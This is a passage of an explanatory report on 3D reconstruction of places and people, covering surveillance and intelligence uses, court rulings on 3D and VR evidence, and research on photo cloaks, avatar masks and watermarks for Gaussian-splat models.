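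| EU directive | Arguable as "similar material" | Covered if public and likely to cause serious harm | Not covered |

None of these laws fits an assault on someone's avatar while they are using it. British police opened an investigation into an alleged attack of this kind on a girl's avatar, and PC Gamer's *UK police begin first-ever investigation into sexual assault in the metaverse* reported it as the first such investigation. Under English law, sexual assault requires physical touching, so that charge wasn't available, and the suspects might not have been in the country. The Week's *Rape in the metaverse* notes that Britain's Online Safety Act covers such spaces but puts the duty of care on the companies that run them.

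## What can be rebuilt from footage of places and events?

Software can turn pictures that different people took with different cameras into one 3D scene if the pictures overlap enough. It reproduces walls and furniture well, sometimes to within a few millimetres. It does much worse with people who were moving and with anything no camera recorded, and these errors aren't always visible in the finished scene. Police want such scenes for investigations, intelligence agencies want them for planning, and lawyers have started using 3D scenes of various kinds in court.

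### Lining up strangers' pictures

Strangers' pictures go through the same camera matching as pictures from a planned capture. If a tourist's phone, a news drone and a police officer's body camera all recorded the same square, and their pictures share enough details, such as the corner of a pharmacy sign, the software can fit one model to all of them. This works regardless of who took the pictures or why, but the software can't place a picture that shares nothing with the others.

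A minute of body camera footage is a rough scan of everything the wearer walked past, because the camera moves. A wall-mounted camera provides only one viewpoint, even if it records for months.

Precision depends heavily on how far apart the cameras were. For two cameras side by side, the error in a point's distance is roughly

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{f\,b}\,\Delta p$$

where z is the distance to the point, b the gap between the cameras, f the focal length in pixels and Δp the matching error in pixels. Take a wide-angle camera with f = 960 (a 90-degree view in a picture 1,920 pixels across), a wall 20 metres away and a matching error of one pixel. If the cameras are one metre apart, the distance to the wall is uncertain by about 42 cm. If they are ten metres apart, the error drops to about 4 cm.

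When cameras are very far apart, the same object can look so different in each picture that the software fails to recognise it. For example, pictures of a house from a drone show mostly the roof, while those from the street show mostly the front door. Standard methods assume a continuous range of viewpoints, and *Drone and Ground Gaussian Splatting for 3D Building Reconstruction* (2024) describes an attempt to combine drone and ground pictures without any from the heights in between. *Unconstrained Large-scale 3D Reconstruction and Rendering across Altitudes* (Joshi, Carney and colleagues, 2025) lists further problems with real footage: too few images, a mixture of cameras with unrecorded positions, and inconsistent lighting. Because a splat's colours include the lighting, photos taken at noon and dusk give conflicting colours for the same wall. Some newer software learns a separate colour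 correction for each picture.

### What happens to people who were moving

Developers who want a clean model of a public square usually remove passers-by, who appear in some photos but not others. They either detect people in each photo and ignore those pixels, or give little weight to any part of a photo that the others contradict. The model then shows an empty square, perhaps with a faint smear where somebody lingered. A man who slept on a bench throughout may appear as solid as the bench. A person's absence from such a model is therefore no evidence that they weren't there.

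Keeping people in a reconstruction requires knowing when each frame was recorded. Analysts can line up clips by a shared sound, such as a bang, but sound takes about 0.3 seconds to travel 100 metres. A person running at 5 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so analysts must correct for each camera's distance from the bang. When two cameras film the same person at the same instant, software can triangulate the positions of the joints. With one camera, it has to estimate them, typically by fitting a generic body mesh, as the phone-video avatar systems do, and assuming that the feet touch the ground.

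The quality of that estimate depends on how many pixels the person fills. At 50 metres, the wide-angle camera from the example above covers a strip 100 metres wide, so each pixel spans about 5 cm. A pair of shoulders is about nine pixels across, and a phone in someone's hand is at most three pixels long, which is too few to tell it from a small pistol. An animator can still place a detailed figure there, and a viewer would then see the person as sharply as the street.

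### The US intelligence programme

The largest government project on this subject with published aims is Walk-through Rendering from Images of Varying Altitude (WRIVA), run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA releases WRIVA BAA* covers the June 2022 call for proposals. The programme started in July 2023 and IARPA planned for it to run 42 months, so it should end around the start of 2027. IARPA's *Walk-through Rendering from Images of Varying Altitude* names six lead contractors, including Raytheon's research centre, Johns Hopkins University and the research institute SRI International.

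IARPA says it wants personnel to be able to train and rehearse in a photorealistic model of a site before they go there, when few good pictures of it exist. The software is meant to combine ground-level photos with images from traffic cameras, drones and satellites. IARPA lists intelligence agencies, the military and law enforcement as users and gives disaster relief as an example use. SRI describes its own system, PRINCE, in the same terms and mentions the Hawaii fires as the kind of event where a quick model would help. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches WRIVA program* reports that the program aims to give personnel virtual "ground truth" about places that are difficult or impossible to view. "Ground truth" overstates what a model built from few pictures can provide, since much of it would be inferred.

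WRIVA requires software to estimate where and when a picture was taken from what it shows, if that data is missing. This apparently minor requirement is the part of WRIVA that matters most for privacy. Many people assume that a photo without a location tag can't be placed on a map, which would no longer be a safe assumption for any photo with enough background in it. Tracking individuals is not among the published aims, but software that can locate untagged photos and process traffic-camera footage would be useful for tracking whether or not anybody designed it for that.

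Johns Hopkins, MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory test the contractors' systems, and the programme has released images for an open contest, the *ULTRRA Challenge 2025*. The contest gets harder in stages, starting with a limited number of images from one ground-level camera, then moving to several different cameras, then to a mixture of ground, security and airborne cameras, and then to a larger area. It scores the rendered images by how similar they look to real ones. This is a reasonable test of a rehearsal model, but a poor way to detect that a doorway is 10 cm too far to the left.

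### Crime scenes

Many police forces already record crime scenes in 3D, often with laser scanners, which measure the distance to millions of points. Police Magazine, a US trade title, says the scans let investigators examine items whose importance they only recognised later. *How Calgary Police Service takes digital case files to the next level*, published by Leica Geosystems, which makes the scanners, describes police in Canada attaching body-camera, phone and surveillance footage to a scanned scene so that an investigator can see where each recording belongs. In Britain, Police Professional's *3D laser imaging transforms crime scene analysis* reports that courts and inquests accept reconstructions from laser scans and that investigators use them to test witness statements.

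The next step is to make the scene searchable. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich are working on this with the Bavarian State Criminal Police Office, which already builds 3D models from hundreds or thousands of photographs. TUM (2026) says the software should be able to answer requests such as "I am looking for a red jacket" or "Show me all sharp objects". The team has finished methods for recognising objects and for discarding photographs that add nothing. It is now working on calculating whether people in particular positions could have seen each other. The state police forces of Bavaria and Hesse will adopt the methods gradually, and the collaboration runs until the end of 2028. In the long term, patrol officers might capture scenes with smartphones.

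Splatting looks accurate enough for at least some of this. Cho and Woo (2026) built splat models of mock crime scenes and compared measurements in them with the real objects. The mean errors were 0.25 to 0.65 mm in a preliminary test and 1.73 to 3.58 mm in the main one. Measurements of large objects such as desks and doors were reliable, while those of small or thin ones such as bloodstains had larger relative errors. A 2 mm error is 0.1% of the height of a two-metre door but 20% of the width of a 1 cm bloodstain, and a bloodstain's shape can matter. This kind of test can only measure objects that the model contains, so it gives no error rate for parts of a room that nobody photographed.

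### What this adds to surveillance

A new viewpoint contains only what was in the original pictures, plus whatever the software guessed. It is useful to an investigator because it combines the pictures. It can be hard to tell from the pictures alone whether a man on a balcony could see into a particular window, or how tall he was. In an aligned scene, the investigator can work out both by measuring, though distance and image resolution limit the accuracy.

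Joining up movements is a larger change. Two street cameras with a gap between them produce two unconnected clips. Once both cameras are in one scene, an analyst knows that the gap is, say, 35 metres of pavement, that a walker at 1.4 metres a second needs 25 seconds to cross it, and therefore which frame of the second clip to check. If the same figure appears on time, face recognition isn't needed to link the two clips, and a clear face in either one identifies the person in both. (European biometric law would then come into play for whoever ran the identification.)

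In 2020 Baltimore's police had aeroplanes photograph most of the city for around 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene and match it with footage from cameras on the ground. In 2021 a US federal appeals court held that the programme broke the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because it let police work out people's movements over many days without a warrant. That reasoning would probably also apply to a permanent 3D model of a city that draws on its street cameras. It is less likely to apply to a model of one street made after a single shooting, which seems much closer to ordinary detective work.

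When officers search a flat, whatever they don't notice before they leave traditionally stays unnoticed. A detailed scan keeps the book titles, the medicine packets and the letters on the table, and software that can interpret requests can look for any of them years later, perhaps in connection with another offence. It can also look for a guest's jacket or a flatmate's possessions. A court could limit what police may search for in the model, as courts sometimes do with seized phones. The Munich project's public description sets out what the software should find but does not mention such limits.

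### Homes

Most people's homes are easier to rebuild from an old property advertisement than from anything the police hold. An advertisement often includes several wide-angle photos of each main room and sometimes a floor plan that gives the scale. Some agents also commission a 3D tour, which is already a volumetric capture. The pictures can stay online after the sale, when the home is occupied by a family that never agreed to them. The furniture will have changed, but the doors, windows and locks may be the same. A stalker can learn a lot from the photos alone, and a 3D model would add distances and sightlines, such as where on the street someone could stand to see into the bedroom.

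With a room-scanning phone app, a guest, tenant, cleaner or plumber can record a room in minutes by walking around it. The owner may take this for ordinary filming, and some apps process the scan on the app company's servers.

The usual remedies alter or remove individual pictures. Google blurs faces and number plates in Street View and will blur a whole house if a resident asks. About 244,000 households in Germany asked before the service opened there in 2010. But a blur in one company's pictures doesn't affect anyone else's, and if 39 of the 40 photos behind a 3D model have the house blurred, the fortieth can still provide the detail. To keep the house out of the model, the operator has to blur it in every photo before fitting or delete that part of the finished model. Property websites often let a verified owner take down old photos, but this doesn't remove copies or models already built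 from them.

A likeness right can't fill the gap because it protects a person's identity, not a house. Copyright doesn't help the occupant either, because it usually belongs to whoever took the photos or paid for them. Under US law, even the architect can't stop people from taking pictures of a finished building that is visible from a public place. Property law protects against entry more than against images. In 2010 a US appeals court rejected a Pittsburgh couple's privacy claim over photos of their house that Google had taken from their private drive. The court allowed them to sue for trespass, and they received one dollar. French law gives owners slightly more protection. France's highest civil court held in 2004 that owners have no exclusive right over the image of their property but can object if someone's use of it causes them an abnormal disturbance.

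Inside the home, legality depends mainly on how someone got the pictures. Secretly filming a bedroom is unlawful in many places, but building a model of it from photos that a property agent lawfully published generally isn't, even though the model could be just as revealing. In the EU, a model linked to an identifiable occupant can count as personal data, which gives the occupant rights to object and to ask for deletion. However, the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it wouldn't apply to a guest who keeps the scan at home.

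The US Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police need a warrant to learn about the inside of a home with sense-enhancing technology that is not in general public use, in that case a thermal camera. Software that rebuilds a room from pictures taken through a window might once have fallen under this rule, but that argument weakens as more people have such software on their phones.

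### Is a reconstruction a record of what happened?

Starling Lab published a reliability scale in June 2025 that ranks photogrammetry highest, radiance fields and splats in the middle, and AI video generators lowest. The generators can extend one image into a clip that may have little to do with the real place.

The scale is useful, but a finished file doesn't show which step on the scale it came from. As Starling Lab notes, people can feed frames from a generated video into splatting software. The output is a normal splat, with the same 59 numbers for each Gaussian as one built from a careful capture. The scale also ranks whole methods, while reliability varies within a model. A splat of a kitchen may be accurate to 2 mm at the worktop and entirely invented behind the fridge.

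Suppose a witness says she stood in a doorway and saw a man pick up a knife from a table 6 metres into the room. Three metres from her, a partition sticks out 20 cm from the left-hand wall. Her line of sight passes 30 cm from that wall, so it clears the partition by 10 cm. But a coat was hanging over the partition's end, and none of the photos shows the edge. The software was trained on thousands of other rooms, where partitions tend to be wider, so it draws a plausible one 40 cm wide. In the model, the partition hides the table from the doorway. The model can therefore make an honest witness look like a liar even if the measured parts of the room are all correct to within 4 mm.

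Older splatting software often makes the opposite error, leaving out an unphotographed wall and opening a line of sight that didn't exist. A Gaussian also has no hard surface, so somebody has to decide when a view counts as blocked. Three faint leftover blobs with an opacity of 0.3 each let through 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34% of the light. A program that counts a view as blocked when less than half the light gets through would classify the witness's view as blocked, but with a cut-off of 10% it would classify the same view as clear.

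How much this matters depends on the margin. Fat Pencil Studio's *Judge throws out 3D model*, by a modeller who testifies in court, describes a police shooting in Portland, Oregon, in which an aerial camera recorded flashes from a gun. The modeller didn't know exactly where the aircraft was, but under any reasonable assumption, the man accused of firing was so far outside the camera's view at that moment that the flashes could not have come from his gun. The witness in the doorway had a margin of only 10 cm, so nobody should decide her case on a surface that no camera recorded.

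Starling Lab suggests two ways to help viewers. One is to link points in the scene to the authenticated photos behind them, which is a matter for provenance records. The other is to mark where the software has filled a gap. That should be feasible, because the software has each camera's position and can count how many photos show a given surface. Starling Lab also hopes that AI systems with a better understanding of space could judge whether filled-in areas are reasonable. That would catch a staircase that leads nowhere but miss the partition, which looks reasonable despite being 20 cm too wide.

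### Figures that a judge wouldn't allow

In *United States v. Astarita* (Jones, 2018), a federal judge in Oregon considered the difference between measured surroundings and inferred people. FBI agent Joseph Astarita was on trial, accused of lying about whether he had fired at the truck of Robert LaVoy Finicum, one of the armed protesters who had occupied a wildlife refuge. The government's expert built a 3D model from video and placed a figure of Astarita in it with his rifle aimed at the truck.

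Judge Robert Jones excluded the figure. According to The Spokesman-Review, he wrote that the video was so poor he was "unconvinced" the method could accurately place the people or their poses. OPB's *Judge Denies Prosecutors 3-D Model Of Scene In LaVoy Finicum Shooting* quotes his finding that the image would suggest "a degree of certainty that cannot be justified". He allowed a model of where the vehicles stood. The modeller at Fat Pencil Studio, who uses similar methods and had worried about the ruling, noted that Jones largely avoided addressing whether camera matching is reliable. A jury later acquitted Astarita.

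In 2024, a court in Washington state rejected an AI-sharpened video that the defence had offered in a murder case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the court found that the software used opaque methods to represent what the AI model "thought should be shown". The case did not involve a Gaussian splat, but the same objection applies to a splat that contains surfaces no camera recorded.

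### The Florida headset hearing

On 17 December 2024, Judge Andrew Siegel of Broward County put on a VR headset at a hearing in the case of Miguel Rodriguez Albisu, the owner of a wedding venue. Prosecutors had charged Albisu with aggravated assault for waving a gun at guests, and he claimed immunity under the state's "stand your ground" self-defence law. Olmeda reports in *Virtual reality in the courtroom* that the judge allowed the headset over the prosecutor's objection but didn't promise to allow it in front of a jury.

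Starling Lab cites this hearing as an example of reconstructions reaching the courts. The judge viewed a scene that an artist had designed to illustrate a defence expert's opinion, not a capture of the venue, according to Local 10's *Broward judge dons virtual reality headset* (2024). It showed the event from Albisu's point of view, with angry guests surrounding him and his back against the bar. Guests had filmed him holding the gun and shouting "Get out!" The defence lawyer argued that the VR version showed more clearly how his client had perceived the situation. That may be so, but no camera or scan could establish what he perceived.

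In *Virtually Unheard Of*, Mughal (2025) recounts that the judge asked how anyone could verify the scene's accuracy and know that nobody had tampered with it. Mughal wants courts to treat VR evidence like forensic simulations, in which a computer calculates what happened and the party offering it has to prove the method reliable. Ordinary animations face a lighter test because they only illustrate what a witness says. Trusty, a former prosecutor, objects that any polished VR exhibit hides the contradictions between witnesses that a jury is supposed to weigh, because somebody has already decided whose account to draw. Mughal also cites research in which jurors who viewed a crime scene in VR reached more consistent verdicts. That consistency is reassuring only if the scene was accurate, because jurors who all see the same inaccurate scene can also agree.

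The hearing set no precedent for juries. Christensen (2025) reports in *Corruption allegations target Southwest Ranches, Davie PD and State Attorney Pryor* that in March 2025 the judge still hadn't ruled on immunity, and Albisu's lawyers had asked an appeals court to make him rule.

### The rules on AI evidence

Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs illustrative aids in US federal courts, took effect in December 2024, the same month as the Florida hearing. A party may show an aid if it helps the jury understand and the risk of unfair prejudice doesn't substantially outweigh that help, but the aid isn't evidence and normally stays out of the jury room. A federal court could therefore let jurors see a scene like the Florida one without accepting it as proof. If an expert offers a reconstruction as proof, Rule 702 requires reliable methods and sufficient data.

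The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has also drafted two on AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains why neither is close to taking effect. Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to AI output that a party offers without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule and redrafted it. Under the other, a working draft of Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, someone who claims that an exhibit is fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no need for this rule yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

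Neither draft mentions 3D scenes. The deepfake draft defines generative AI as a system that emulates the characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content, which describes splatting fairly well. But its trigger is fabrication, and the operator who built the room with the 40 cm partition fabricated nothing in the ordinary sense, since every photo was genuine and the software filled a gap. The redrafted Rule 707 has better tests, such as whether the output rests on sufficient data, which the partition's edge would fail. Its definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions", which describes a network that infers unseen walls better than it describes software that fits Gaussians to photographs. However, the rule would apply only when no expert testifies, and in practice most reconstructions come with one.

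Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could not take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee planned to hear from technical experts at a symposium in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing rules are mostly sufficient, except when non-expert witnesses repeat an AI system's conclusions, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

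Canada has chosen guidance over new rules. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, summarises non-binding advice that warns judges about both fakes that pass as genuine and genuine footage dismissed as fake. An Ontario court has already rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

For a 3D scene, the most practical idea in the American drafts is the committee's suggestion, in its notes to Rule 707, to consider whether the other side can reproduce or audit the output. A lawyer who receives only a fly-through video of the room can't do either. With the source photos and the camera positions, an expert could check within an hour or so whether any picture shows the end of the partition.

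## Can people stop their photos or avatars from being reused?

Courts see a reconstruction only after someone has made it, but several research groups are trying to act earlier. Some alter photos before they are posted so that 3D software fails on them, and others alter finished avatars before they are shared. The photo alterations mostly work only against the software they were designed for, and the best-tested method loses much of its effect after ordinary compression. The avatar alterations hold up better, but they only mislead face recognition and other AI systems, and people still see a usable likeness.

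### Photos that make reconstruction fail

An early attempt, *Shielding the Unseen* (2023), slightly distorts photos so that software can't fit a radiance field to them. Song, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Cloak*, instead target Triplane Gaussian Splatting (TGS), a network that turns one picture of an object into a splat within seconds. TGS predicts a cloud of points from the picture and then adds colour and detail to it. Song and colleagues found that small pixel changes could easily derail the point cloud, while attacks on the network's other features did little. Their method works as follows:

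1. The owner chooses a wrong shape, such as a flat letter A.
2. The software runs TGS on the photo and measures how far the predicted points are from that letter.
3. It calculates which way each pixel would have to change to bring the two closer, and changes it very slightly.
4. It repeats this 100 times, never letting a pixel move more than a fixed amount from its original value.

Anyone who then runs TGS on the photo gets a useless model that shows the letter from one side. The owner can use the letter as proof of where the photo came from.

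Song and colleagues tested cloaking on about 2,000 pictures of objects. They compared the model built from each cloaked photo with the model built from the untouched one. A low PSNR means the two models differ a lot, so the protection works. On one of the two picture collections, the weakest cloak gave 12.5 dB, a typical error of about 60 brightness steps out of 255. Random noise of the same strength gave 23.4 dB, or about 17 steps.

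Compression removes much of the cloak's protection. In a separate test, the cloak gave 11.1 dB on the untouched file, 14.7 dB after light JPEG compression (quality 90) and 20.1 dB after heavier compression (quality 60). Reducing the resolution gave about 19 dB. At 20 dB, the cloak does roughly as much damage as the strongest random noise in the main test. Social media sites routinely shrink and recompress uploads, so a cloaked photo would probably lose much of its protection before a stranger downloaded it.

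A cloak also has to work on software its owner doesn't know about. Song and colleagues damaged the output of a second system, LGM, on three examples, but they appear to have computed new cloaks for it, so the result doesn't show that a cloak made for TGS would work on LGM. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in newer networks that build a splat from two photos in a single pass. The paper presents its method as an attack, but a photo's owner could use it for protection. Changing each pixel by at most 8 steps ruined the output of all three networks tested. But an alteration computed for one network barely affected another, because the networks differ in design and training.

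Larger networks may be even harder to mislead. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) reports that simple alterations and fixed patterns fail against VGGT, a large general-purpose reconstruction network, and that misleading it took a generator trained specifically against it. *DefenseSplat* (2026) proposes filtering altered photos before fitting a splat, which would help anyone trying to get around a cloak.

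### Confusing the camera matching

Software that builds a 3D model from many photos works out where each camera was by matching details between the photos. *PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) disrupts this step by placing the same small checkerboard in the same corner of every photo. The software treats the checkerboard as a real object in the scene. A real object would shift within the picture as the camera moved, but the checkerboard stays in the same place, so the software gets the camera positions wrong.

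On synthetic objects, a checkerboard patch 12 pixels wide in an 800-pixel picture cut PSNR from 33.0 to 18.1 dB, and most of the rendered views came out completely black. The patch worked less well in real scenes because it blended into busy backgrounds. A patch 2% as wide as the picture left PSNR at 30.6 dB, and lowering it to 15.6 dB took a patch a quarter of the picture's width, which is easy to notice. Anyone who notices the patch can crop it off. Wadekar and colleagues warn that newer matching networks may resist the method. Avatar systems that use a single photo don't match camera views, so the patch has no matching step to disrupt.

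The share of altered photos matters too. In the tests on synthetic objects, altering 5% of the photos had almost no effect, 25% gave inconsistent results and 50% was enough. Few people control half the photos of themselves, since friends, employers and event photographers post them too.

*PoInit-of-View* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) attacks the same matching step with changes spread across the whole picture. The same changes work against several reconstruction programs because all of them depend on that step. In an auditorium scene, the software could place only 7 of 298 cameras. But the altered photos scored 27.8 dB against the originals, a typical error of about 10 steps per pixel on the 0–255 scale, which is large for a change meant to be invisible.

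These studies tested objects, rooms and outdoor scenes, so they don't show whether the same methods would stop somebody from making an avatar of a person. The closest work on faces is *Silence is Golden* (2025), which alters a portrait so that software can't animate it from a sound recording. It targets software that produces flat talking-head videos, not 3D models.

### How cloaks for ordinary photos fared

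Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) alter selfies so that face-recognition systems fail to link them to other photos of the same person. In 2021 Evani Radiya-Dixit, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that a system's operator could defeat both tools by training on altered photos or waiting for a better network. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple steps, such as enlarging a picture with off-the-shelf software, also removed most of the protection offered by tools that guard artists' styles against image generators.

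The owner of a photo has to choose the alteration before posting it, while anyone who wants to reuse the photo can look for a way around the alteration later. A photo cloaked in 2026 has to withstand the reconstruction software of 2030. 3D cloaks have the same disadvantage. Qiao and colleagues found that protection failed to transfer between networks, which suggests that a cloak may already be ineffective against some software on the day the photo is posted.

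### Masking a finished avatar

An avatar's owner has more options, because the owner can alter the model itself. *AEGIS* (Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which someone obtains an avatar file and renders it to pass a face check, turning the head when the liveness test requires it. AEGIS masks the avatar by changing the file once, and the masked avatar then plays at about 120 frames a second. Putting a Fawkes mask on each rendered picture wouldn't help, since the thief has the unmasked file, and it would take about two seconds per frame on a high-end laptop.

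The method starts from a finished head avatar of the kind Qian and colleagues developed and changes only the three numbers that set each Gaussian's base colour. The software does the following:

1. It renders the original avatar from the front and runs three face-recognition networks on the picture.
2. It renders the avatar from five random angles, up to about 29 degrees up, down or to either side.
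3. It runs the same networks on these pictures and scores how closely each one matches the original.
4. It changes the base colours slightly, in whatever direction lowers the similarity, and then repeats steps 2 to 4, for 200 rounds in all.

In symbols, it looks for the colours

$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\bar{s}(C, v)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert C - C^{0} \rVert_{\infty} < \varepsilon$$

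where C⁰ is the original set of colours, s̄ is the similarity averaged over the networks, and E averages over camera angles v. The condition on the right means that no colour number may change by more than ε. In the standard splat format, an ε of 0.2 allows a change of about 14 brightness steps out of 255.

Wolkiewicz and colleagues masked 60 avatars built from the Munich recordings and tested each with a fourth network that the software had not used. They also rendered every avatar from a grid of 81 angles, because a thief who has the file can choose the most revealing view. Their recommended "weighted" setting allows larger changes to the eyes and nose than to the skin, forehead and scalp.

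| Mask | Matched to the real person from the front | Matched from at least one of 81 angles | PSNR against the unmasked avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | Identical |
| ε = 0.1 | 27% | 98% | 35.0 dB |
| ε = 0.2, weighted | 1.25% | 36% | 32.7 dB |
| ε = 0.2 | 0% | 18% | 29.6 dB |
| ε = 0.3 | 0% | 3% | 26.8 dB |

The masks also worked against Face++, a commercial recognition service. It matched every unmasked avatar, 3.3% of those with the recommended mask and none with the even mask at 0.2. But the results don't support the claim that the mask works from every angle. At the recommended setting, software can still identify about a third of the people if the thief picks the right angle, and the tests stopped at 29 degrees, well short of a full profile.

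The masks survive compression far better than the photo cloaks do. Wolkiewicz and colleagues processed the rendered pictures in 49 ways, including heavy JPEG compression, blurring and AI face restoration. With the even mask at 0.2, the network matched 0.44% of avatars on average and at most 3.33%. With the recommended mask, it matched 4.83% on average, rising to 15% when they combined denoising, face restoration and compression.

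In a trial on ten people, they also tried changing the other numbers in each Gaussian:

- Changing positions, or the 45 numbers that make colour depend on viewing direction, hid identity completely but damaged the picture. Structural similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell to 0.71 and 0.58 respectively, compared with 0.88 for base colour.
- Changing opacity or rotation kept the picture closer to the original, but the network still matched 100% and 80% of the avatars.
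- Changing size left 10% matched.

Base colour was the only choice that hid all ten people from the network while keeping the picture reasonably intact.

### What the mask doesn't stop

The mask is supposed to leave a face that people still recognise, but Wolkiewicz and colleagues didn't ask any viewers whether it does. Software that guesses a person's traits gave the same gender before and after the recommended mask for 91% of avatars, but the same race for only 46%. They attribute the changes in race to shifts in skin tone. Some users would object to those shifts more than to the privacy risk.

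If the mask works as intended, it stops a stolen avatar from fooling banks' software, but not from fooling relatives. A thief can still put the masked avatar on a video call or into a sexual scene, and viewers will still recognize the person. The mask could even make the copies harder for that person to find, because a face-search service might miss them.

The robustness tests altered the rendered pictures, not the avatar's own colours. A thief who has the file could try to repaint the Gaussians to match an ordinary photo of the victim, and the code behind the mask is public. *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (2026), a survey, cites findings that changes hidden in a splat's colour values are easy to detect statistically. Those findings don't show that anyone can undo this mask, but that is the obvious thing to test next. The mask also doesn't protect against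 systems that measure a face's 3D shape, because it changes only colour.

### Hiding traits, or showing another face

A stranger can also show an avatar to an AI chatbot and ask the person's age or ethnicity. *3D FaceShell* (Bondurant, Das and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the answers wrong by adding 50,000 faint Gaussians just around the avatar's surface, leaving the avatar itself unchanged. An image generator produces a face in the same pose with opposite traits, such as a different age and hair colour. The software then adjusts the colour and opacity of the added Gaussians until two image-reading networks rate the avatar as similar to that face. A penalty limits visible changes around the eyes, nose and lips.

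The tests used 100 celebrity heads. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, gave the planted false traits 31% of the time, up from 3%, and wrong traits of any kind 50% of the time, up from 15%, so it was still right about half the time. VideoLLaMA3, an open model, gave the planted traits 47% of the time from the camera angles used in training and 36% from a new angle. The method deliberately keeps the person recognisable, so it does not prevent impersonation, and it works only on still avatars. OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly refused to answer questions about faces, which protects people without any change to their avatars, but only from users of that model.

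AI editors can also change a splat from typed instructions, such as a request to alter someone's clothes. *AdLift* (2025) modifies a splat so that such editors fail on it, but the tests used general scenes, not avatars.

Wilson and colleagues propose limiting who sees the user's real face. A headset would show it to friends and coworkers, but in public spaces it would show a different realistic face of roughly the same age, gender and race. Their example is an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting in virtual reality, where a stranger who identified a member would also learn why that person was there.

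The method relies on avatar generators that store identity separately from expression and pose, as a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. One version, AvatarRotation, rotates that direction by an angle the user chooses. Rotating it 60 degrees lowers its cosine similarity to the original to 0.5, and rotating it 90 degrees lowers it to 0. These scores compare identities as the generator represents them, so a separate face-recognition system may score the two faces differently. The other version, AvatarLDP, adds random noise calibrated to give differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about the original from the result. Both run on the headset, so other users, apps and servers never receive the real identity numbers.

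### Photos that are already online

None of these methods removes a photo from the internet, and one ordinary photo is enough to make an avatar. A mask on a shared avatar does not stop someone from building a replica from a holiday picture. Using a different face in virtual reality helps only if nobody there can connect the user to photos elsewhere.

Masking still helps somewhat, because an avatar from a careful capture is more useful to a thief than one a network inferred from a snapshot. It helps most when someone has a detailed avatar and few public photos. Actors and politicians benefit much less, because anyone can find enough footage of them to fit a good model from scratch.

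## Does a watermark survive in a 3D model?

Watermarks in 3D models survive most ordinary handling, such as compressing the file or rotating the model, but no published method survives every way of copying a model. Marks designed for rendered pictures tend to vanish when someone moves part of a model into another scene, and marks hidden in the Gaussians probably vanish when someone rebuilds the model from pictures. The marks protect whoever owns the file, who may not be the person it shows.

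### Two places to hide a mark

A watermark carries a short message, usually a string of bits that identifies the owner. The number of bits is its payload, and the share a decoder reads correctly is its bit accuracy. Guessing gets half the bits right on average, so an accuracy of 50% means the message is lost.

Some methods change the model slightly so that every picture rendered from it contains the message, which an image decoder can read. The owner can then check a screenshot without the suspect file. Other methods put the message in the numbers that describe the Gaussians, so the owner needs the file itself.

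The best-known methods for radiance fields read the mark from rendered views, and their accuracy falls as the message gets longer. *SemGuard* (Shi, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) lists CopyRNeRF, one of these methods, at 91% bit accuracy with a 16-bit message and 60% with 48 bits. WateRF, a later method, drops from 96% to 86%. Marks for splat models do better.

### Marking the pictures

*GaussianMarker* (2024) describes a typical method for marking rendered views. The software adds new Gaussians to a finished model in places where they would hardly show, and leaves the existing ones unchanged. It then renders the model from many cameras and passes the images to HiDDeN, a 2018 network that hides messages in ordinary images and reads them back. The software adjusts the new Gaussians until the decoder reads the right message, with a penalty for visible changes. The owner has to repeat the process for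 every model, and in later tests it took between 2 and 17 minutes per model.

With a 48-bit message, Shi and colleagues report 98.3% accuracy, while *MarkSplatter* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.9% for the same method. The lower figure comes from single objects, which often fill only a small part of the picture and so give the decoder fewer marked pixels.

Shi and colleagues' method, SemGuard, changes only the colour values of existing Gaussians. Its decoder is trained to read messages mixed with the features of unmarked photos, so that it can separate the message from the scene's content. The decoder correctly read 98.7% of the bits in a 48-bit message, and the marked pictures differed from the unmarked ones by only about 2 brightness steps out of 255. But it was trained on unmarked pictures of the same scenes that were later marked, and a company marking a stranger's avatar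 might not have such pictures.

### Marking the Gaussians

Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NGS-Marker*, put the message into the model so that any small region of it holds a complete copy. Their method works as follows:

1. The software takes a patch of 8,192 neighbouring Gaussians from one of 24 training scenes.
2. One network, the injector, changes the patch's numbers slightly according to a message. Another, the extractor, tries to read the message from the changed patch.
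3. Training adjusts both networks until the extractor succeeds and the patch still looks the same when rendered.
4. To mark a new model, the owner sets the injector aside. The software picks random patches of the model, damages them a little, runs the extractor on them, and adjusts the model's own numbers until every patch yields the owner's message.
5. To check a suspect file, the owner feeds patches of it to the extractor, without rendering anything.

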